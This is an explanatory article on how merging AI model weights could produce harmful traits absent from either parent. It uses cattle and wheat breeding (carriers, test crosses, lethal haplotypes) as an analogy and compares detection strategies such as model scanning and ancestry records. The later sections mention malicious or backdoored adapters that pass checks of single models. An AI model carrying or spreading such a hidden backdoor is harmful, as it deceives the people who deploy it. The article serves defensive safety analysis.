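# Hidden harmful traits that appear only when AI models are merged

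## How models are merged and how traits are inherited

Model merging combines the weights of two or more existing AI models into a new model, usually without further training. The weights are the numbers inside a neural network that determine what output it gives for a given input. A small language model has a few hundred million weights, and a large one has hundreds of billions. During training, a program sets their values by repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce that error.

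Few people train a language model from scratch, because it costs too much. Most start from a base model, a general model that a company has trained and published, such as those in Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen families. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, such as mathematics problems or conversations in Japanese. Fine-tuning keeps the arrangement of the model's weights and changes most of their values only slightly. Often the developer leaves the base model unchanged and trains only an adapter, a small set of added weights. People share adapters as separate files, which anyone with the right base model can attach.

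Thousands of fine-tuned models are available on public sites, the largest of which is Hugging Face, and merging lets people reuse them without the original training data. A user chooses the parent models and a few coefficients, and an ordinary computer can then merge them, sometimes without a graphics processor. Crisostomi (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, put merges at roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models. The thesis also gives the standard example of why merging is useful, in which a model that can write code and a model that speaks Japanese merge into one that can code in Japanese, which neither parent could do alone. Merging is a safety problem because it could also produce a harmful ability that neither parent had.

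### The merging formula

The usual arithmetic comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They subtracted the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model and called the difference a task vector. It is a long list of numbers, one for each weight, that records how far fine-tuning moved that weight and in which direction. To merge several parents, the software scales each task vector by a mixing weight, the share that this parent gets, and adds the results to the base:

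merged weights = base weights + (mixing weight 1 × task vector 1) + (mixing weight 2 × task vector 2) + …

If a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 in one parent and 0.8 in the other, the task vectors have the values +0.4 and −0.2 at that position. With a mixing weight of 0.5 for each parent, the merged value is 1.0 + (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × −0.2) = 1.1. The software repeats this calculation at every position.

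Because the two mixing weights add up to 1, the result is simply the average of the parents. They need not add up to 1. With a mixing weight of 1 for each parent, both changes land on the base in full and the merged value is 1.2. The difference matters most where the parents changed a weight in the same direction. If both had moved it by +0.4, averaging would give +0.4 again, while adding the full task vectors would give +0.8, further than either parent ever went. (Real changes are much smaller than in this example. In the language models that Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined in *Language Models are Super Mario*, fine-tuning typically moved a weight by no more than 0.002.)

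When parent models have changed a weight in opposite directions, plain averaging cancels part of both changes. Two popular refinements try to limit this interference. TIES, introduced in *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023), keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, typically the top 20%, and resets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then picks the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. DARE, introduced by Yu and colleagues, deletes a random share p of the changes in each task vector and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the expected total the same. The resulting vectors then go into an ordinary merge. Yu and colleagues could delete 90% or even 99% of the changes with little loss of ability.

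For the example weight, TIES picks the upward direction because 0.4 is larger than 0.2, and it drops the −0.2. If the +0.4 survived trimming, the merged value at full scale is 1.4 instead of 1.1. DARE with p = 0.9 has a 90% chance of setting the +0.4 to zero and a 10% chance of rescaling it to +4.0. The same two parent models can therefore produce many different merged models, depending on the merging method and the mixing weights.

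### How much of a parent survives

Task vectors carry behaviour as well as skill. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. When they subtracted that task vector from the base model, the share fell to 0.8%. They also merged image classifiers. Merges of two task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate specialist models, and the best merge of all eight specialists kept 91.2%.

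In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026) tested the standard merging methods on Laya, a model with 421 million weights that answers multiple-choice questions. They trained four specialists, each with one extra skill, and measured how much of each specialist's gain over a plain fine-tuned model survived merging. Averaging the four kept 52% of the gains. Adding the full task vectors kept 42% and lowered general accuracy by 9 points, and DARE did not repair the damage. TIES kept 64%. A single model trained on all the data together did better than any merge.

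In their simplest test, which is also the most informative about inheritance, Khan and colleagues merged one specialist at a time, in equal parts, with the plain fine-tuned model. The merged models kept 75% to 83% of three of the skills but only 33% of the fourth, resistance to misleading instructions planted in the text. Even blending would have kept about half of each. Replacing one specialist with another that differed only in its random starting seed changed the result of the four-way average by up to 8 points and that of the full sum by up to 23. Before running the new experiments, Khan and colleagues also turned published explanations of merging into ten numerical predictions, seven of which failed.

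This result comes from one small model with synthetic test data, and larger models may well merge more smoothly. Still, it is a reason not to predict a merged model's behaviour from its mixing weights, since a parent that contributes half of the weights does not contribute half of each trait.

### Why the parents must match

The formula adds numbers position by position, so the parents need the same architecture, meaning the same number of layers, of the same sizes, connected in the same way.

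Sharing an architecture is usually not enough for two models to merge well. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of ten neurons has more than 3.6 million equivalent orderings. Two networks trained separately from random starting points will end up with unrelated orderings, so neuron 5 in one has nothing to do with neuron 5 in the other. Crisostomi explains that averaging them mixes up unrelated features and destroys what both networks had learned. Researchers have built methods that reorder one network to fit another before merging, but the open-source community mostly avoids the problem by merging models fine-tuned from the same base. The base model's pre-training has already fixed the order of the neurons, and fine-tuning changes the model too little to disturb it.

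A shared base also keeps the parents close together. In a survey of the field, Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a standard bound for the average of two trained models. Loss is the error that training tries to reduce, and the bound says how much worse the average can be than its parents:

loss of the average − mean loss of the two parents ≤ (L / 8) × (distance between the parents)²

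Here L measures how sharply the loss can curve as the weights change. Halving the distance between the parents reduces the worst case to a quarter. This is reassuring about general competence but is little evidence of safety, because loss is an average over many examples. A merged model could have a low loss and still give harmful answers to a narrow set of requests that hardly affect the average.

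Because merging requires a common base, merges happen almost entirely within families of related models, much as breeding happens within a species. A merged model has parents, which often have parents of their own, and it is useful that someone could in principle record the whole pedigree. Breeders have long used such records, and they have terms for traits that skip a generation.

### Gene variants, carriers and test crosses

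A gene variant, or allele, is one version of a gene. Most animals and many plants have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass on one of them at random to each offspring. A variant is dominant if one copy is enough to produce its effect, and recessive if the effect appears only when both copies are that variant.

An animal with one faulty recessive copy of a gene and one sound copy is therefore healthy but can pass the fault on. Geneticists call such an animal a carrier. NHS Genomics Education, the British health system's genomics training service, defines a carrier as an individual who has a variant associated with a genetic condition but not the condition itself. By extension, a carrier model seems sound but can contribute to a defect in models merged from it.

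Breeders can't identify a carrier by its appearance, so they look at its offspring. In a test cross, they mate the animal with one that has two copies of the recessive variant. Mouse Genome Informatics' *Testcross*, a glossary entry from an American mouse genetics database, describes the two outcomes. If the tested animal has two dominant copies, all of its offspring show the dominant trait. If it has one hidden recessive copy, half of them show the recessive trait. The counterpart for models is a trial merge, made only for testing.

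### Two ways for sound parents to have defective offspring

A recessive defect appears when an offspring inherits the same faulty variant from both parents. Write A for the sound variant and a for the faulty one, and mate two carriers, each with one copy of both:

| | Second parent passes on A | Second parent passes on a |
|---|---|---|
| First parent passes on A | AA: sound | Aa: sound, but a carrier |
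| First parent passes on a | Aa: sound, but a carrier | aa: affected |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so each offspring has a 1-in-4 chance of the defect. If only one parent is a carrier, none of the offspring can have the defect, but each has a 1-in-2 chance of being a carrier. The faulty gene can be passed down this way for generations before two carriers mate.

A complementary defect occurs when two different variants, usually of separate genes, cause harm together but not apart. Biologists describe such cases with the Bateson-Dobzhansky-Muller model, in which variants that evolved separately are harmless in their own lines but become incompatible when a hybrid combines them. A 2021 review, *Hybrid Incompatibility of the Plant Immune System*, summarises the model.

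In *Autoimmune Response as a Mechanism for a Dobzhansky-Muller-Type Incompatibility Syndrome in Plants*, Bomblies, Lempe and colleagues (2007) traced one such defect to its genes. They crossed two healthy strains of thale cress, a standard laboratory plant. The hybrids developed dying patches on their leaves and never flowered. One strain supplied a variant of a gene region that the team named DM1 (for "dangerous mix"), and the other supplied a variant of DM2. When the researchers bred each variant separately into a third, ordinary strain, the plants looked normal. When they crossed those two lines, the disease came back. The DM1 gene resembles known disease-resistance genes, and the hybrid's immune system was attacking its own tissue.

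The table for this defect shows whole crosses between purebred plants, which pass the same variants to all of their offspring:

| | Mate has neither variant | Mate has the DM2 variant |
|---|---|---|
| Plant has neither variant | all offspring healthy | all offspring healthy |
| Plant has the DM1 variant | all offspring healthy | all offspring sick |

One copy of each variant was enough to cause the defect here, and this seems to be typical. According to a 2016 review, *Evolution and Molecular Control of Hybrid Incompatibility in Plants*, most of the genes behind this kind of hybrid disease are dominant. It would therefore be wrong to call the defect "recessive", even though it stays hidden in the parents, as a recessive trait can.

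Breeders have to look for recessive and complementary defects in different places. Mating within a family tends to bring out recessive defects, because close relatives are more likely to share a rare faulty variant. A complementary defect can stay hidden for as long as a purebred line breeds with itself, because the line lacks the partner variant. To find other plants with the DM1 variant, Bomblies and colleagues had to cross the strain that carried the DM2 variant with other strains. They tested 46 strains from around the world, and only one of those crosses produced the same disease.

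They also measured how common such defects are. Of 861 different crosses between 280 strains, 20 (about 2%) gave sick hybrids, and at least five separate combinations of genes were responsible. The team grew these plants at 16 °C, a typical temperature in the wild. At 23 °C, within the normal laboratory range, all the hybrids they tested recovered entirely or mostly. A breeder who made one of these crosses but grew the seedlings at 23 °C could therefore have missed the defect.

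Cattle breeders have long dealt with recessive defects, which appear only when a calf inherits two copies of a faulty gene. Wheat breeders have dealt with complementary defects, which appear only when different genes that are harmless alone are combined. A merge could in principle go wrong in similar ways, although a merged weight is one blended number and not a pair of copies. Some merges are harmful because one parent was already harmful, either openly or behind a hidden trigger, and a good enough test of that parent would have caught it. Testing the parents doesn't help if each is safe alone. It is therefore important to ask whether two safe parents can produce a harmful merge, and how anyone could detect it before other people download it and merge it again.

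## How breeders find parents that carry a hidden defect

A hidden defect does little damage in an animal that leaves few offspring. Artificial insemination made the problem much larger in cattle, because one bull's frozen semen can produce many thousands of calves. Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, born in 1962, was one of the most prolific bulls in the history of the Holstein, the main dairy breed. Howard (2016) reported that he had 16,000 daughters and 500,000 granddaughters, and that his chromosomes made up almost 14% of the genome of American Holsteins. Chief carried one copy of a gene variant that kills embryos with two copies. *Selected Monogenic Genetic Diseases in Holstein Cattle* (Gozdek, Mucha et al., 2024) gives an estimate of 525,000 lost pregnancies over 35 years, at a cost of $420 million to the dairy industry.

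Chief's own calves showed no sign of the problem as long as their mothers did not carry the variant. The risk came when his descendants mated with each other. If the same carrier bull is a calf's grandfather on both sides, each of the calf's parents has a 1-in-2 chance of being a carrier, and two carriers have a 1-in-4 chance of producing an affected calf. The calf's overall chance of being affected is therefore 1 in 16.

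Shared ancestors of this kind are hard to avoid. Fritz, Capitan and colleagues (2013) note in *Detection of Haplotypes Associated with Prenatal Death in Dairy Cattle* that only 10 to 20 ancestors account for half the gene pool of a typical dairy breed. The geneticist Van Eenennaam points out in *Managing Genetic Defects*, a guide for beef breeders, that the best bulls don't carry more harmful variants than other cattle. They are just more likely to appear on both sides of a pedigree.

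Breeders have to find the carriers of a defect because removing affected animals hardly helps once a variant is rare. If a share q of all copies of a gene is faulty and animals mate at random, q² of the animals are affected and 2q(1 − q) are carriers. *The Genetics of Inherited Abnormalities in Livestock* (Goonewardene, 1982) uses the example of a defect that affects 1 calf in 100, where q is 0.1 and 18% of the animals are carriers. With a defect that affects 1 calf in 10,000, 2% are carriers, or about 200 for every affected calf. Culling every affected animal for ten generations would only reduce the first defect from 1% of calves to about 0.25%.

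### One defect from founder to DNA test

Bovine leukocyte adhesion deficiency (BLAD) is a recessive disease of Holsteins. An affected calf's white blood cells lack a protein they need to pass from the bloodstream into infected tissue, so the calf dies of common infections. The oldest known carrier is Osborndale Ivanhoe, a bull born in 1952. His son Penstate Ivanhoe Star and his grandson Carlin-M Ivanhoe Bell, both among the most prominent bulls of the breed, were also carriers.

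Researchers identified the disease only in 1989, 37 years after Ivanhoe's birth. Affected calves had no obvious deformity, so a farmer who lost one to pneumonia had little reason to suspect its parents. A DNA test followed in 1991. In *Relationship of Bovine Leukocyte Adhesion Deficiency with Genetic Merit for Performance Traits* (1996), Powell, Norman and Cowan tracked the share of carriers among young American bulls entering trial service for artificial insemination. Among bulls with a reported test, the share rose from 5% of the 1986 intake to 23% of the 1989 intake. Three bulls had fathered 74% of the 1989 carriers. The share then fell to 8.5% in 1991, 0.4% in 1992 and zero in 1993 and 1994.

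This rapid decline describes only the bulls that companies chose to try out. Powell and colleagues warn that the variant became rare much more slowly in the general population, where the cows still carried it. Reporting was also incomplete. At least half of a carrier bull's sons should be carriers, but only 44.7% of reported sons were, probably because some owners discarded carrier calves without telling the breed association. Even if every untested bull in the 1989 intake was free of the variant, 11% of that intake were carriers.

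The 44 carrier bulls still in service in 1995 were better than the other bulls on almost every trait, so some breeders suspected that the variant itself improved milk production. Powell and colleagues compared the bulls' daughters with what their pedigrees predicted, and found no benefit from the variant and a slight loss of milk protein. They concluded that it had become common by chance, because a popular family carried it. Gozdek and colleagues, however, mention studies in which carrier cows gave more milk than their half-sisters. Whether or not the variant increases milk production, selecting for good performance did nothing to remove the defect.

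A DNA test for one defect also doesn't show whether an animal carries another. Carlin-M Ivanhoe Bell carried a second recessive defect, complex vertebral malformation, which deforms the spine and usually kills the calf before birth. In *A novel method for rapid and reliable detection of complex vertebral malformation*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2012) tested 587 Chinese Holstein bulls for both defects and found 8 carriers of BLAD and 56 of the spinal defect.

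### Pedigrees and test matings

Breeders who have seen a defect but don't know the gene behind it must work from family records and offspring. An animal with one known carrier n generations back has a (1/2)ⁿ chance of having inherited the variant from it. In *Genetic Defects in Beef Cattle* (2011), a guide for farmers, Spangler and Anderson give the chance as 50% for a carrier parent, 25% for a grandparent and 12.5% for a great-grandparent. Powell and colleagues advised owners of untested cows to check six or seven generations of males, and after seven generations the chance is 0.8%.

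A pedigree can only raise or lower suspicion that an animal is a carrier, but a single affected calf proves that both of its parents are carriers or affected themselves. Each healthy calf makes it less likely that a parent is a carrier, by an amount breeders can calculate, but no number of healthy calves can prove that it isn't one.

When a carrier bull is test-crossed with affected cows, half of his calves should be affected, so the chance that all n calves are healthy and he goes undetected is (1/2)ⁿ. If the cows are known carriers instead, each calf has a 3-in-4 chance of being healthy, and the chance of missing him is (3/4)ⁿ.

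Breeders can also mate the bull with his own daughters. If he carries the variant and their mothers did not, half of the daughters are carriers. Each calf from these matings has a 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 chance of being affected, so the probability that none of n calves is affected and the bull goes undetected is (7/8)ⁿ.

| The bull's mates | Chance that a carrier bull has n healthy calves and no affected one | Calves needed to bring this to about 1% |
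|---|---|---|
| Affected cows | (1/2)ⁿ | 7 (0.8%) |
| Known carriers | (3/4)ⁿ | 16 (1.0%) |
| His own daughters | (7/8)ⁿ | 35 (0.9%) |

(Goonewardene gives 15 calves for known carriers, which leaves a risk of 1.3%.)

The last row is an official rule. The American Angus Association's *Guidelines for Progeny Testing of Bull in Accordance with Rule 300* require normal calves from at least 35 different daughters, which the association describes as 99% confidence that the bull is not a carrier. Thirty-five calves from a single daughter would be poor evidence because, even if the bull is a carrier, she has a 1-in-2 chance of not being one, and then none of her calves could be affected.

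The 99% figure is the chance that the test would have exposed a carrier. The chance that a particular bull is still a carrier also depends on his chance before the test. For the son of a known carrier, that chance is 50%, and it falls to 0.9% after 35 healthy calves. A bull from a family with few carriers has a lower chance before the test, and so a lower chance after the same result.

Mating a bull with his own daughters takes more calves than using affected cows or known carriers, but it tests for all recessive defects at once, including any that nobody has yet described. This works because his daughters have inherited half of whatever he carries, while the other cows can reveal only the defect that they carry themselves. In a 2009 proposal to beef breeders, Thallman suggested doing this routinely with elite bulls, producing 16 to 32 calves per bull, of which 2 to 4 should be affected if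 he carried a given defect. By the formula above, a carrier would still go undetected 12% of the time with 16 calves and 1.4% of the time with 32. These risks apply to each defect separately, so even with 35 calves, if a bull carried ten unrelated defects, there would be about a 9% chance that at least one went undetected.

The arithmetic is valid only if the parentage is right, the breeder counts every calf, and an affected calf is recognisable. To address each condition, the Angus association checks the DNA of the daughters and calves, sends inspectors, and requires owners to report abortions and deaths, with a vet's written finding on the cause. An owner who uses more than 35 daughters must account for all the offspring, since otherwise he could leave out a deformed calf.

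Incomplete penetrance, where some animals with two faulty copies look normal, is harder to guard against. If only half of such animals show the defect, a carrier bull will have 1 visibly affected calf in 16, instead of 1 in 8, among the calves he sires with his daughters. The risk of missing him after 35 calves rises from 0.9% to about 10%, and reducing it to 1% would take 72 calves.

Goonewardene describes a Canadian herd in which the penetrance of arthrogryposis, a defect that cripples the limbs of Charolais cattle, seems to have depended on the other genes present. A farmer mated a purebred Charolais bull with cows of other breeds, mainly Shorthorns, then mated the daughters with a second purebred Charolais bull. Of the 15 calves from the second mating, 7 were crippled. If both bulls had been ordinary carriers, only about 2 would have been expected. Goonewardene concluded that both bulls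 had two copies of the faulty gene, and that purebred Charolais had accumulated other genes that suppressed the defect, which the crossbred calves lacked. The second bull did have weak front legs and could barely stand. The sample is small and the explanation is partly a guess. If it is right, the defect can stay largely hidden within a line even in animals with two copies and appear when the line is crossed, so matings within the purebred line could easily have missed it.

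Test matings are also slow and expensive. By the time a bull's daughters have calves of their own, he may be too old to be useful. A cow has so few calves that testing her could take her whole life. In the 1940s and 1950s, American beef breeders had to deal with "snorter" dwarfism, a recessive defect that a 1956 survey linked to 50,000 Hereford cattle in 47 states. Van Eenennaam writes that pedigree analysis and test crosses virtually eliminated it from the Hereford breed. But proving that an animal wasn't a carrier cost so much that breeders gave up some entire lines, which must have included many non-carriers.

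### Finding lethal variants by the animals that are missing

None of these methods works well if the affected embryo dies early. The farmer sees no deformed calf, only a cow that has failed to become pregnant, which happens for many other reasons. This is how Chief's variant went undetected for decades.

Breeding companies had meanwhile begun to read the DNA of young cattle on a large scale to predict their milk yield. Laboratories read tens of thousands of markers, which are positions where the DNA commonly differs between animals. A haplotype is a run of neighbouring markers that animals inherit together, and it shows which ancestral piece of chromosome an animal has. In 2011 a team led by the American geneticist Paul VanRaden realised that these data could reveal lethal variants even though every animal in the database was alive. If no animal has two copies of a common haplotype, the embryos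 that had two copies probably died.

With N animals and random mating, a haplotype that makes up a share q of all copies should produce about N × q² homozygotes, meaning animals with two copies of it. With 10,000 animals and a share of 3%, that is 9 animals. Sahana, Nielsen and colleagues (2013), in *Novel Harmful Recessive Haplotypes Identified for Fertility Traits in Nordic Holstein Cattle*, required at least six expected homozygotes and none observed. If a haplotype is harmless and six homozygotes are expected, the probability of seeing none by chance is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. For a haplotype with a share of 1%, reaching six expected homozygotes takes 60,000 animals, so the method is weak at detecting rare variants.

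VanRaden's team applied it to North American Holsteins, Jerseys and Brown Swiss and, according to Gozdek and colleagues, found five new lethal haplotypes. The team named the three in Holsteins HH1 to HH3. HH1 marks the variant that goes back to Chief. According to OMIA, an online catalogue of inherited disorders in animals, the search also picked up the region of the BLAD gene. This was a useful check because the team already knew this defect was real.

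Fritz and colleagues repeated the search in about 76,000 French cattle and found 34 suspicious haplotypes. They then looked at the insemination records for matings between carrier bulls and daughters of carrier bulls. As with the daughter matings above, an eighth of these embryos should have two copies. If all of them died, the share of inseminations that led to a calf should fall by 4.75 to 6.25 percentage points. Three of the clearest cases were:

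| Haplotype and breed | Homozygotes expected | Homozygotes seen | Fall in calving rate, heifers | Fall in calving rate, cows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH1, Holstein | 18 | 0 | 9.9 points | 4.9 points |
| HH4, Holstein | 49 | 0 | 5.8 points | 1.7 points |
| MH1, Montbéliarde | 131 | 0 | 6.0 points | 4.8 points |

The fertility records are important because a shortage of homozygotes can have other causes. Only 9 of the 34 French haplotypes reduced fertility in both heifers and cows. One of the 34 marked syndactyly, a fusion of the toes that isn't lethal. Affected calves were missing from the database because nobody proposes a deformed calf for breeding. In the Nordic data, the haplotype with the largest shortage had no effect on any of the four fertility measures that Sahana and colleagues checked. Among 1,000 harmless haplotypes, each with six homozygotes expected, two or three should have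 none by chance.

A small sample can make a gene variant look more harmful than it is. *Identification of deleterious recessive haplotypes and candidate deleterious recessive mutations* (Sasaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant in Japanese Black cattle that looked damaging. None of 517 bulls had two copies of it, although about three were expected to. The researchers then tested 2,720 cows and found seven living animals with two copies, so the variant was either harmless or only sometimes harmful.

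Breeders can get much stronger evidence from fewer animals if they know which parents are carriers. When two carriers mate, a quarter of their offspring should be homozygotes, however rare the variant is in the population. Derks, Megens and colleagues (2017), in *A systematic survey to identify lethal recessive variation*, used this in commercial pigs, where the breeding company had tested both parents and offspring. For one haplotype, with a share of 4.3%, they had 47 tested offspring from matings between carriers. They expected 11.75 homozygotes and found none. If the haplotype were harmless, the probability of that would be about one in a million. With random matings, they would have needed more than 6,000 pigs to expect as many homozygotes. Two-thirds of the surviving offspring of two carriers should be carriers themselves, and 32 of the 47 were. The missing piglets were found as mummified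 fetuses, which averaged 1.97 per litter from two carriers, compared with 0.34 per litter from a carrier and a non-carrier.

The haplotype is only a marker for the faulty gene, and a bull can have one without the other. Fritz and colleagues compared one haplotype with a direct test for the spinal defect that Bell carried. Of 244 bulls with the defective gene, 209 had the haplotype, but so did 225 bulls without the defective gene. Breeders who relied on the haplotype would have missed 14% of the carriers, and more than half of the bulls they identified as carriers would not have had the defective gene.

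Statistical methods that use many markers can do better. Biscarini, Schwarzenbacher and colleagues (2016), in *Use of SNP genotypes to identify carriers of harmful recessive mutations*, trained several such methods to recognise carriers of a variant that kills young calves. The most accurate one misclassified only 0.2% of the Fleckvieh cattle in the study. But only 4% of these cattle were carriers, so the overall error rate mostly reflects how well the method classified non-carriers. It missed 4.4% of the carriers. A different method had a slightly higher overall error rate but missed only 1% of the carriers, which makes it better for a breeder who wants to avoid the defect.

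### How wheat breeders use testers

Searching for missing homozygotes would not reveal a complementary defect, because the harm comes from combining variants of two different genes. Wheat breeders have known one such defect, hybrid necrosis, for decades. Two healthy varieties can produce offspring whose leaves progressively die, in severe cases before the plant can set seed. One parent has a variant called Ne1, and the other has a variant of a separate gene, Ne2. Both variants are dominant, as in the thale cress hybrids.

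A breeder with 100 varieties could make 4,950 different crosses between them and cannot try them all. It is much cheaper to cross each variety with two testers, one variety known to have Ne1 and another known to have Ne2:

| Variety being tested | Offspring with the Ne1 tester | Offspring with the Ne2 tester |
|---|---|---|
| Has neither variant | healthy | healthy |
| Has Ne1 | healthy | dying |
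| Has Ne2 | dying | healthy |

There is no row for a variety with both variants, because it would itself be sick. Two hundred crosses are enough to classify all 100 varieties, and the breeder can then predict the outcome of the other crosses without making them. If 30 varieties have Ne1 and 20 have Ne2, 600 of the possible crosses will give necrotic offspring. (Plant breeders also use common testers to measure combining ability, which is how well a line's offspring perform in general.)

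Each cross needs few seedlings. Wheat normally pollinates itself, so an established variety is practically purebred, and when a purebred Ne1 plant is crossed with a purebred Ne2 plant, all the offspring inherit both genes. A bull that carries a hidden defect, by contrast, can have a dozen healthy calves by luck. The wheat breeder also needs to choose the right partner for the cross. Crossing a variety with an Ne1 tester would not reveal that the variety has Ne1, even with thirty-five seedlings, because they would all be healthy.

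The result can still be unclear because both genes come in stronger and weaker versions, and two weak ones may produce a hybrid that yellows late and still sets seed. Growing conditions also affect the result. More seriously, the testers detect only the pair of genes they were chosen for. Wheat has another complementary defect, hybrid chlorosis, which turns the leaves yellow and involves a different pair of genes, so a variety can pass both necrosis tests and still produce sick offspring. Breeders could choose testers for necrosis only after somebody had made a bad cross and worked out which parent contributed which gene.

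### What breeders do with carriers

The mildest measure is to label the animal and leave the decision to the buyer. From January 1992, the American Holstein association added *BL to the names of BLAD carriers and *TL to the names of bulls that had tested free. The Angus association uses C for a tested carrier, F for an animal free of the variant, and P for a potential carrier, which is an untested animal with a carrier among its ancestors. The P keeps buyers from mistaking a missing test for a clean result. Labels only help if buyers see them, and Spangler and Anderson urge farmers who sell carrier cows at auction to disclose the cows' status.

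Labels also allow farmers to keep using carriers. A farmer can safely mate a carrier bull with cows that are free of the same variant, but has to test any calves kept for breeding. Some farmers use carriers only to produce animals for slaughter, which ends the line. Inbreeding-checker software from the British farming body AHDB flags matings that could produce affected calves, although AHDB cautions that the software's estimates do not replace a conventional test.

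Culling is quicker but costs more. American insemination companies stopped trying out BLAD carriers, and Poland has required a BLAD test for breeding bulls since 1999. For the newer lethal haplotypes, Fritz and colleagues recommend gradual selection, because each one explains only a small part of the fertility problem and removing every carrier would be expensive for little gain. *Distribution of Recessive Genetic Defect Carriers in Holstein Friesian Cattle*, a recent survey, reports that 6.7% of the Polish bulls sampled carried HH5, another lethal haplotype. There are also too many harmful variants to cull every carrier. Van Eenennaam cites an estimate that the average human carries about 2,000 harmful recessive variants and thinks the number in cattle is probably similar, so a breeder who rejected every carrier would have no animals left.

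Which matings are safe depends on the kind of defect. Cattle breeders avoid mating two carriers of the same recessive variant, but they can mate carriers of two different ones without producing affected calves. Wheat breeders can cross two Ne1 varieties but have to keep Ne1 away from Ne2, so a breeder who mistook this complementary defect for a recessive one would separate the wrong parents. To combine the good traits of an Ne1 variety and an Ne2 variety, breeders can first cross one of them with a variety that has neither, select descendants that have lost the harmful variant, and use those for the final cross.

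## Four views on where to look for the harm

Anyone who wants to stop harmful merges from spreading can check each published model, its ancestry, combinations of models, or the finished merge. Breeders do the equivalent when they examine individual animals and plants, keep pedigrees, make test crosses and watch for defective offspring. These checks can be used together, but people's time and computing power are limited, so it matters which comes first.

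Several parties could look for the harm: the uploader who publishes a model, the hosting platform that distributes it, such as Hugging Face, whoever merges it with other models, and whoever deploys the result. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They argue that each party needs its own safety procedures, because the original developer's controls do not transfer with the weights. They describe hosting platforms as "where oversight actually happens", but add that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when somebody uploads a modified copy.

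Who is responsible for a harmful modification remains unsettled. Under the EU's code of practice, as Tse and colleagues describe it, a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Someone who merges models without testing the result can hardly know whether the change meets that condition.

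### Check every published model

One argument for checking each model on its own is that it takes fewer checks than testing every merge. A platform with 1,000 adapters for the same base model needs 1,000 checks, but people could merge those adapters in 499,500 different pairs. One check also protects every later merge that uses the adapter. If an adapter openly gives harmful answers, the platform can remove it before anyone builds on it.

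Platforms already scan models on a large scale. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied the public database of Protect AI, a security company whose warnings appear on Hugging Face. By April 2025 the database held 4 million scans of 1.4 million model repositories, and by January 2026 it listed 16,977 vulnerable models. The scans look for dangers such as code that runs when someone loads the file, not at how a model answers harmful requests.

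Security specialists want similar care with adapters. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in a software-security foundation's list of risks, warns that a malicious adapter can compromise a sound base model. According to the trade publication SC Media, the foundation recommends scanning adapter files for anomalies, testing them adversarially and using registries that require files to be signed.

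Even simple checks find many faulty adapters. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) proposes two to run before merging. The adapter's declared base model must exactly match the one in the merge, and the adapter's total change to the weights must be large enough to have an effect. Only 7.5% of 80 randomly chosen public adapters passed. One adapter offered for Llama 3.1 came from Llama 3. A merge that included it, made by adding the adapters' full changes, lost 21.7 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, compared with 9.2 for a merge of adapters that had passed both checks.

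These faults damaged ability, which is easier to check than safety. Aharon and colleagues call their checks "necessary but not sufficient", because an adapter can pass them and still contain a backdoor. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) mentions an earlier method that judged each model alone and flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models. A carrier tested alone would pass even a perfect test of behaviour. Supporters of individual checks therefore have to find signs of the hidden trait in the weights, or accept that they will miss it.

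Uploaders could run the checks, but careless and malicious ones will not, so the platform has to do most of the checking. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that platforms already struggle to find and remove models that break their content policies. Models differ in architecture, and thousands of new ones may arrive in a day.

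### Record and verify ancestry

Someone who discovers a harmful model also needs to warn the people who use its descendants, which requires identifying those models. Nobody can recall an open model, and Tse and colleagues note that a corrected version helps only if downstream developers adopt it.

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a map in which arrows lead from each model to those made from it. If a model has a known bias, anyone could follow the arrows and alert the users of its descendants. People could also use the map to estimate missing information. Among 17,500 relatives of the model Mistral-7B, only 300 had a score on a test of truthfulness. When Horwitz and colleagues estimated a model's score from its five nearest relatives with known scores, they were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a baseline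 that ignored ancestry. Such estimates are more useful for visible traits that run through a family than for hidden defects, because the relatives of a model with a hidden defect may look sound too.

Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence that warnings don't carry over to a flagged model's descendants. In their study, 136 of the flagged models had 419 fine-tuned descendants, which people had downloaded 22,963 times. Only 43 of the descendants had a warning of their own. The other 376 were not necessarily dangerous, since a developer can remove some of these faults by saving the model in a safer file format. But of the 24 descendants of one popular flagged model, only 4 had switched to the safer format, and the scanner had not examined most of the 24. The evidence also comes from fine-tuned models rather than merged ones, and a merge may not pass on a harmful trait as reliably as a copy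 keeps its file format.

Under this approach, the uploader names the parents, the platform verifies and displays them, and mergers and deployers look them up. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users had managed to trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Both groups complained of undocumented base models and information scattered across sites.

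Publishers and users disagreed about the remedy. Publishers mostly wanted standard names, consistent version numbers and a visual family tree, while users wanted compulsory documentation and disclosure of parent models. The users' proposals would give more work to publishers, who already name lack of time as their main reason for incomplete documentation. Few of the people invited replied, so the percentages are rough, and those who replied may care more about documentation than most.

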